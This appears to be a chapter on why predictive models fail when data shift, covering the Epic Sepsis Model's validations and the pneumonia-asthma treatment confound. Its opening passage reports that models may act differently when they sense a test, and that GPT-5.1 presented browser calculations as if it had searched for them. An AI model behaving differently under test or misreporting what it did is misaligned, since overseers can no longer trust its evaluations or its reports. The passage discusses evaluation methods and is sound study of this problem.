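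Counting remarks gives only a lower limit, because a model can behave differently in tests without writing anything about them. Developers also can't discard the transcripts that contain such remarks and trust the rest, because that would assume the model took the situation to be real whenever it made no remark. Ulichney and Coston found that the same sort of assumption about missing information was very damaging when it failed.

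A better approach is to build tests from real conversations. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a method that takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. The new model rarely treated these conversations as tests. After release, the developer can test whether the results carry over by comparing the predicted rate of each kind of misbehaviour with the rate in real traffic. In one case the method revealed that GPT-5.1 was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as if it had searched for it.

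The new assumption is that next month's conversations will resemble last month's, apart from the change of model. Like the assumption of covariate shift between two hospitals, it may fail if the new model attracts different users or is given tasks the old one could not do. It is also harder to apply to agents, because a model's first action changes what happens next, and the old record does not show how a website or a colleague would have responded to a different action. Somebody has to simulate that response, and the simulation may again look like a test.

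Tests can miss rare behaviour even when the test conversations are perfectly realistic. If 100,000 conversations contain no example of a serious misbehaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 (at 95% confidence). A service with a million conversations a day could then have 30 cases a day, which the developer would detect only by monitoring real use.

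## The Epic Sepsis Model and accuracy carried from one hospital to another

Sepsis is a reaction to an infection so severe that it damages the patient's organs. About one in three people who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other conditions. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model to help staff find patients with sepsis sooner. The model recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour on a scale from 0 to 100, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

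Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record, including whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

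### What researchers found in Michigan

External validation tests a model on data from a place or time that its training data did not come from. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They studied 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

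The model also raised alerts for 18% of patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Of those roughly 6,900 hospitalizations, only about 840, or 12%, involved sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Epic disputed the study. Its spokesperson told TechTarget that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The Michigan researchers had reported the same 183 patients as evidence against the model, because they were only 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Both descriptions are accurate, but at the researchers' threshold the model would have generated alerts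 on about 38 hospitalizations for each of those 183 patients.

The objection about the threshold applies to the number of alerts but not to the AUC, which does not depend on any single threshold. Tuning would probably not have changed the AUC either. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the first version had fixed coefficients, so a hospital could change when the model raised an alert but not how it ranked patients.

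### A different definition of sepsis

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis somewhat differently. Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

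Changing the definition of the label is a Y|X shift. Dutta and colleagues measured how much such a change can affect the AUC of the model's second version. They ran the model on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians the scores. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 (the definition most common in research) and 0.85 with the CDC's definition. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition.

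A different definition could therefore explain a good part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's. But the two versions of the model work differently, so the nine-point range for the second version is only a rough guide to the first.

### A different mix of patients

A later research letter compared the first version's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

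The researchers presumably used the same definition at all nine hospitals, in which case it can't explain the differences between them. But nine hospitals are too few to show which of the three characteristics matters most, because large referral hospitals tend to have all of them.

The mix of patients can change the AUC even if covariate shift holds exactly. Suppose a model gives a septic patient a higher score than a non-septic one 70% of the time among patients admitted to a ward. The hospital has 900 admitted patients without sepsis. It then starts to count 2,000 people who visit the emergency department and go home the same day, none of whom has sepsis, and septic patients outscore them 97% of the time. The AUC for the whole hospital becomes

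$$\frac{900 \times 0.70 + 2000 \times 0.97}{2900} \approx 0.89,$$

although neither the model nor any patient's risk has changed.

Using the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. A hospital's AUC therefore depends heavily on how many such visits the researchers include.

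### Scores that came after the doctor's orders

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. If the model uses those orders as inputs, its score rises because the doctor already suspects sepsis. An alert at that point is correct but gives the doctor little new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect for the first version. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan's academic medical center between 2018 and 2020, and took each patient's highest score before each of three cut-off times. A score of six or more counted as an alert. This was the hospital's own threshold, within Epic's suggested range of five to eight.

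| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalizations, so alerts in the last row were correct about as often as alerts on randomly chosen patients would be. The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests (lactate in the blood rises when tissues lack oxygen). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The AUC was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues discarded only the scores that followed a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they discarded only those that followed an order for fluids.

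Clinicians' orders explain only part of the drop, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information about each patient. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours. Patients without sepsis therefore had many more scores from which to take the highest, which probably lowers the AUC and may be why it fell slightly below chance.

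Even so, changing the cut-off at one hospital, with the same definition of sepsis, moved the AUC by up to 0.40. Epic's figures and Michigan's differed by 0.13 to 0.20, so timing alone could explain the gap. According to the University of Michigan's account, the 0.63 excludes scores from after a clinician had intervened. But that figure nearly matches the 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues found when they excluded only scores from after patients met the criteria, so it probably still includes many scores that followed an order.

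Timing and definition are also hard to separate in Epic's own figure. If onset is defined as the moment a clinician intervenes, an earlier order, such as a blood culture, can indicate that antibiotics are about to follow. A model could then predict the label well from signs that a doctor was already investigating.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's first version detected 14.7% of sepsis cases across 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments. Its median warning time was zero minutes.

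A sepsis warning may come too late even if it comes before the patient meets the formal criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicts Sepsis-3 two hours ahead would have warned them five hours after they wanted to act.

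### The second version

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Epic told them that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

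The new version was better at all four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. So the first version matched Epic's original claim at one system and fell far short of it at another.

| Health system | Median stay (days) | AUC, second version | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
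| University of Michigan | 0.9 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 1.25 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.2 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.2 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The AUC was highest at the two systems where most visits were short, as expected from the effect of patient mix. Wong and colleagues add that the model seems better at identifying sepsis already present on arrival than sepsis that begins in hospital.

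The thresholds don't transfer between hospitals, even though every system had retrained the model locally. A threshold of 14 was enough to catch 60% of cases in Michigan. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer cases there, and using Michigan's threshold at Emory would have produced many unnecessary alerts.

These figures leave out some of the patients who most needed a warning. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

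The model was also live during the study, so its alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. That would make the alerts look more accurate. A large effect is less likely because Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

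The second version appears to depend less on clinicians' orders. In their silent test, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order. At the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for scores from before any sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis.

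The way researchers combine a patient's scores still makes a large difference. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston to test the version that Epic supplies before any local training. They first used one score per hospitalization, as is usual. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one.

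They then evaluated the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUC was only 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Staff work with individual alerts, so the ratio of false to true alerts is closer to their experience than the AUC. Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can suppress a later warning.

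Dutta and colleagues used a locally trained model and obtained 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight hours. The two teams combined the predictions differently, so the gap between their results does not measure the benefit of local training.

### The assumptions behind the original figure

A hospital that used Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 to forecast the model's performance on its own patients had to make several assumptions. The table lists each assumption with a check that could have shown it to be false.

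| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| Epic's labels identify the patients the hospital would call septic. | Label past patients under both definitions and compare the AUCs. |
| A correct score comes early enough to be useful. | Discard scores that follow the first order for a culture, lactate test or antibiotic. |
| The hospital has a similar mix of easy and difficult patients. | Calculate the AUC separately for patients who went home, patients on wards and patients with cancer. |
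| Patients with the same record have the same risk as at the three original health systems. | At each score, compare the share of patients who develop sepsis with the share in Epic's data. |
| Medical practice has not changed since 2013–2015. | Compare the results year by year. |

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the model's full formula and inputs, along with accuracy measurements and information about its training. Customers may therefore have been able to identify some of these assumptions from the documentation, but documentation can't show whether an assumption holds at a particular hospital.

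Epic could have checked the timing assumption before selling the model, using only its own data, by discarding the scores that followed an order. The other checks need records from the hospital that plans to use the model. That hospital can run the model silently for a few months, as Mass General Brigham did, and compare the scores with the patients' outcomes.

The fourth assumption is covariate shift, and a recent Medicare quality measure gives reason to doubt it. Kamran and colleagues note that the measure encourages US hospitals to treat possible sepsis early. If doctors now order antibiotics on weaker suspicion, an order is weaker evidence of sepsis than it was when Epic collected its data.

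### Measuring instead of assuming

In 2023 Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued that recurring local validation should replace external validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. The hospital could use evidence from other hospitals to choose which models to try, but would make the final decision with its own data.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. A model's performance depends on where and when it is used, but the word "validated" suggests a permanent property of the model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that researchers use "validation" inconsistently, and that readers may wrongly take it to mean approval for clinical use.

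Each of the four health systems has enough patients to determine its own AUC to within about 0.01. But if we treat the four results as random draws from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a fifth system runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. Adding more patients at the same four systems would barely narrow that interval.

External validations also cover only a small fraction of the places that use these models. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health systematically reviewed external validations of Epic's prediction tools, including those for unplanned intensive care and readmission. They found 22 studies published between January 2018 and August 2025, covering 34 sites.

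Local validation also has limits, one of which is that it needs labels. Sepsis labels arrive quickly because software can apply the Sepsis-3 definition to the records within days. But for a model that predicts death within a year, the newest complete results describe patients from a year ago. Quick labels may also be inaccurate. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as not having had it. If the model also missed that patient, the hospital would record a correct prediction. To find such cases, doctors have to read through the records, which is slow and expensive.

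Small hospitals can have too few sepsis cases to detect a fall in accuracy quickly. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals, which serve rural areas, had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. With nine cases, an estimate of the share that the model catches has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 40% could easily go unnoticed for months. Small hospitals can pool their data, but they then need to assume that the model works about equally well at each hospital.

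Every hospital also has to assume that next month will resemble last month. Dutta and colleagues found no sign that performance declined during their study, which is encouraging, but they studied only one health system for less than six months. Suppose a hospital has 30 sepsis cases a month and tests its model every quarter. If the model drops from catching 60% of cases to 40% just after a test, it will miss about 18 more patients before the next test.

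A hospital that validates regularly still assumes much less than the original buyers did, because it relies on its own recent patients rather than on patients from other health systems several years earlier. It can also check its assumption each time new labels arrive, and testing more often reduces the harm when the assumption fails.

### Monitoring between validations

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose to make such monitoring a matter of formal statistical tests instead of occasional manual reviews. They separate two tasks. One is to detect whether the data have changed, and the other is to detect whether performance has fallen by more than an amount $\tau$ that the hospital considers acceptable. If $M_0$ is the performance before deployment and $M_1$ the performance now, the second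 test compares

$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau \qquad \text{with} \qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau.$$

The hospital can then limit how often the test gives a false alarm. To set $\tau$, the hospital must decide in advance how large a decline matters, such as a five-point drop in the share of cases caught.

The performance test needs recent labels. When those are late or scarce, the inputs can still be monitored. However, Dolin and colleagues point out that their test for covariate shift assumes that $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed, and that one usually can't verify this without a separate test. Without that assumption, the test shows only whether the inputs have changed.

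Their test for a changed $p(y \mid x)$ has the opposite limitation, because it compares inputs and labels together and assumes that the inputs have not changed. If a hospital opens a cancer ward in the same month that its doctors adopt a new guideline for antibiotics, the test may detect a change but can't show whether the ward or the guideline caused it.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the harm from misreading a change in the inputs. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded activity may fall because customers are listening less, or because a software fault records some customers' activity as zero. They simulated both and used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of cases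 caught.

When customers really were less active, the estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that performance had not changed. When the cause was the software fault, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. With the fault, many customers with zero recorded activity were still active, so a recorded zero no longer implied the same risk of cancelling.

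In a hospital, fewer recorded lactate results might mean that fewer patients are seriously ill or that the connection to the laboratory has failed. Staff can often tell which by checking the connection, without waiting for labels.

### Rules on disclosure and monitoring

In the United States, a 2024 federal rule called HTI-1 required developers of certified health-record software to tell users about the predictive models they supply with it, including the intended patient population and how the developer had tested the model on outside data. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these requirements. For software that counts as a medical device, Dolin and colleagues cite Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidelines that emphasise continued monitoring of performance in real use. They also cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for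 such monitoring.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more. Providers of high-risk systems must describe the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for the groups of people it is meant to be used on. They must also collect and analyse data on performance after sale. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

Buyers of the first Epic model would have learned from a disclosure of its population that the data came from three health systems in 2013–2015, but not how much of the AUC came from scores calculated after a doctor's orders. For buyers to learn that, a rule would have to require developers to report performance before treatment, the definition of the outcome, and how they combined each patient's scores.

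## Pneumonia, asthma and risk predictions read as treatment advice

In the mid-1990s, a team of US researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted doctors to admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, where care is much cheaper and usually more comfortable. One of their programs learned the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

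The rule that asthma predicts a lower risk of dying from pneumonia was true of the patients in the data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than average. But a doctor who relied on the prediction and sent these patients home would take away the care that had lowered their risk.

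### Fourteen thousand hospital patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used records of 14,199 adults discharged from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each patient's record contains 46 findings, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray results. About 11% of the patients died in hospital.

The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression, a neural network, a set of if-then rules and a method that looks up the 400 most similar past patients. To test how well each model could choose patients for treatment at home, they counted deaths among the patients it predicted would survive. Among the roughly 30% of patients the models rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. All eight error rates were within one percentage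 point of each other.

These are good results, but everyone in the data was an inpatient, so the data contained no information about how anyone would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this and stated the assumption they needed, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. More inpatient records could not have shown this assumption to be false, but a doctor can judge it and would probably reject it for patients with asthma.

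The inputs had a timing problem, like those of the sepsis model. They were each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, and a doctor deciding whether to admit someone doesn't have all of those yet.

### How the researchers found the pattern

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) covers the rule-learning part of the project. An if-then rule about asthma is easy to read, and anyone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can see why it is dangerous to use the rule to decide who should go home.

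The neural network was harder to inspect. On another pneumonia dataset from the project it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, so it was a strong candidate for a clinical trial. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team assumed the network had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to remove it but could not tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead, because they could simply change its weight for asthma.

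Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people can still read. It calculates the probability of death $p$ from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one finding changes the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of findings. (The model used only ten pairs.) Its AUC on the 14,199 patients was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

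The new model also associated asthma with a lower risk of death. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

One proposed repair is to delete the model's asthma term, and another is to redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as other patients with the same findings, which may still be much too low. Redrawing it requires knowing how much asthma should raise the risk, and the data don't contain that number. Retraining the model without the asthma column could hide the problem, because the model might partly infer asthma from related findings such as wheezing.

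Caruana and colleagues don't report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care, or how the others fared. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, attributes the pattern to faster access to care as well as more aggressive treatment. Doctors may also admit people with asthma when their pneumonia is fairly mild, in which case some of them would do well at home. The size of the harm is therefore unknown, and inpatient records aren't enough to determine it.

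### An accurate prediction and harmful advice

Suppose 1,000 patients with pneumonia come to a hospital, and 100 of them have asthma. All 100 receive intensive care, and 8% of them die. Without intensive care, 30% would die. The other 900 receive ordinary hospital care, and 12% of them die. A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 8% for patients with asthma and 12% for the others, and both predictions are correct. They would also be correct at any other hospital that has similar patients and treats them the same way, so external validation there would not reveal a problem.

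The hospital then decides to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Deaths before the rule | Deaths after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 8% | 8 | 30 |
| 900 without asthma | 12% | 108 | 108 |
| All 1,000 | 11.6% | 116 | 138 |

The rule causes 22 extra deaths, all among the patients with the lowest predicted risk.

The formula that explained the income model's failure in Puerto Rico also explains this one, with the treatment $t$ in place of fluency in English:

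$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\,p(t \mid x).$$

The factor $p(t \mid x)$ describes how doctors treat patients. The new rule changes it for patients with asthma, who always received intensive care before and now never do, so their $p(y \mid x)$ rises from 8% to 30%.

Using the model to change treatment therefore causes a Y|X shift, even if the hospital, its patients and the disease stay the same. The forecast holds only if treatment decisions stay as they were. That assumption is easy to leave unstated because "an 8% risk of death" contains no reference to treatment. But the shift is one of the few that a developer can always foresee, since the model's purpose is to change those decisions.

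### Risk among the treated and risk if one treats

Calculating a separate risk for each treatment helps but isn't enough. The probability $p(Y=1 \mid x, T=t)$ is how often the outcome occurs among patients with record $x$ who received treatment $t$. A doctor needs $p(Y_t=1 \mid x)$, the probability of the outcome if the doctor gives treatment $t$ to patients with that record. The two differ when doctors choose the treatment for reasons that also affect the outcome. This is called confounding.

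For example, take 1,000 patients with identical records, of whom 200 are severely ill in a way that a doctor can see but nobody writes down.

| Condition | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 60 of 150 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 50 (2%) | 30 of 750 (4%) |
| All | 61 of 200 (30.5%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

Intensive care lowers the risk of death for both kinds of patient, but those who received it died about four times as often as those who didn't, because most of them were severely ill. If everyone received it, 9.6% would die, compared with 15.2% if nobody did. A model trained on the records would predict a 30.5% risk of death with intensive care and 7.5% without it, and a doctor who compared these figures would wrongly conclude that intensive care raises the risk.

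In an interview for Weights & Biases' *Zack Chase Lipton — The Medical Machine Learning Landscape*, Lipton complained that people who build models to guide treatment are often "estimating conditional probabilities and pretending that they're estimating treatment effects". He pointed out that the two differ especially widely for a patient who, in the historical data, would always have received a different treatment. The invented patients with asthma are an example. They all went to intensive care, so the records contain no patients from whom a model could learn the 30% figure. Overlap fails as it did for the cartoon cats, but here the missing combination is a type of patient and a treatment.

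### Models that stay accurate while patients do worse

Staff who monitored the invented pneumonia model would notice that something was wrong, but only after patients had died. The model's AUC, which is low from the start because asthma is its only predictor, would fall from 0.52 to 0.43, and 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 8% would die.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that sometimes there is no such warning. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to the patients with the best chance of living another six months. A model predicts that chance from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy.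 But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. Six months later, 60% of those with slow-growing tumours are alive, whether or not they had radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40% are alive with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

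| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly. Withholding treatment makes them do worse, so twenty more patients die and the model looks better than before.

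Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple setting with one yes-or-no characteristic, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before the hospital adopts the model, doctors treat either everyone or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients doesn't change. If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely both in patients with the characteristic and in those without it, the AUC can't fall. The policy is harmful if it withdraws the treatment from patients whom it helped, or gives it to patients whom it harms. A policy can be harmful even though the AUC doesn't fall, as with the radiotherapy. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past patients, so even a very good external validation doesn't protect against this harm.

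The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but hospitals do withhold treatment from patients because their predicted outcome is poor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to die soon, but they don't claim that it does harm. They simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects and found harmful policies that raised the AUC, in some cases by more than 0.1, even when the treatment was beneficial on average.

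### Useful models that appear to lose accuracy

Conversely, a model can improve outcomes while its AUC falls. Suppose a model sorts 200 people into 100 with a 30% risk of a fatal heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk. Doctors then start giving the high-risk group a preventive drug that nobody had been receiving, and that group's risk falls to 10%. Deaths fall from 40 to 20. The two groups now have the same risk, so the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it.

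Retraining the model on the new patients would be no better. The model would learn that everyone has a 10% risk, doctors would stop prescribing the drug, and the deaths would return. Asthma probably came to look protective in the records in the same way, because doctors expected patients with asthma to do badly and gave them intensive care.

In the simple setting of van Amsterdam and colleagues, one can work out whether a model did harm from who received treatment before, who receives it now, and whether the AUC rose or fell:

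| Treated before | Treated with the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients likely to do badly | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Patients likely to do badly | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |

This table could easily mislead a real hospital, because it assumes that nothing else has changed the AUC. The sepsis studies found that the mix of patients and the timing of the scores can change it a great deal. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the Epic model's low AUC in Michigan might partly reflect alerts that helped patients, but the AUC alone can't show whether that happened. A silent test like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids this problem, because clinicians don't see the scores and so can't act on them.

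Comparing predicted with actual risks is more informative than the AUC. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. In the heart-attack example, it predicts that 30% of patients will die, but only 10% do. The direction of the error shows whether patients are doing better or worse than before, although a new drug or a bad winter could also cause such a change.

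Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated in use only if, for every group, either the treatment is unchanged or changing it makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That seems too strong, because the pneumonia project was looking for patients who would survive just as often at home as in hospital. A model that found them would stay calibrated when they were sent home, and it would save money and spare them a hospital stay.

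Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed principles that the FDA published in 2021 and 2023 and a paper from the European Medicines Agency. All recommend monitoring after deployment, but mainly of predictive performance. Monitoring predictive performance would have missed the harm in the radiotherapy example.

### When a prediction is enough

Some medical predictions don't need a causal claim. In the same interview, Lipton gives the example of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that models can recognise in photographs of the eye. A doctor who was certain of the diagnosis would know what to do, so a more accurate diagnosis is useful by itself. Lipton also cites Uganda, where researchers trained a model to recognise malaria, tuberculosis and intestinal parasites in microscope images because the region had more microscopes than people trained to use them.

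In these cases, someone has already answered the causal question by establishing that treatment helps people with the disease. That answer might not apply if the model finds much milder cases than doctors used to find. The diagnosis also has to tell doctors something they don't already know. Lipton says that his own early model diagnosed intensive-care patients from their measurements over time, but doctors already knew what was wrong with many of them.

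A forecast can also be useful to someone who doesn't decide on the treatment. In slides for the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model correct for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under current care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The insurer relies on the same assumption as the hospital, that treatment stays as it was, but has a better reason to believe it. It would lose that reason if it stopped paying for asthma patients' intensive care because the model rated them low-risk.

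### Predictions for a stated treatment

The easiest remedy is to state which treatment a predicted risk is conditional on, as van Geloven and colleagues argued in 2020. "An 8% risk of death with intensive care" is much harder to misread than "an 8% risk of death". The developer only needs to know how the patients were treated. This doesn't supply the risk without intensive care, but it makes clear that the number is missing.

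A developer who wants that number has to estimate $p(Y_t=1 \mid x)$ for each treatment under consideration. The difference between two such risks is the effect of choosing one treatment over the other for patients with that record. Observational data are enough to estimate it under three conditions:

- Among patients with the same record, the choice of treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare under it.
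- Every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment.
- The treatment means the same thing in the data as it will in use, so "home" doesn't mean daily nurse visits in one and no care in the other.

The second condition can be at least partly checked by counting. The data can't confirm the first, because it concerns things that nobody recorded. If the 1,000 patients' otherwise identical records noted who was severely ill, one could calculate the risks for each group and average them, which gives the correct 9.6% and 15.2%. Without that note, the data would not reveal the error.

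Cooper and colleagues planned to predict outcomes separately for home and hospital treatment, using a newer dataset that included both. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes that dataset of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues predicted severe complications as well as death from findings that are often available just before the decision to admit, which deals with much of the timing problem.

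*A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derived its rule from 14,199 inpatients and validated it partly on people treated at home. Such data can reveal that a rule fails for outpatients. But doctors chose who went home, presumably for good reasons, so low death rates among outpatients don't show that the patients they admitted would have been safe at home.

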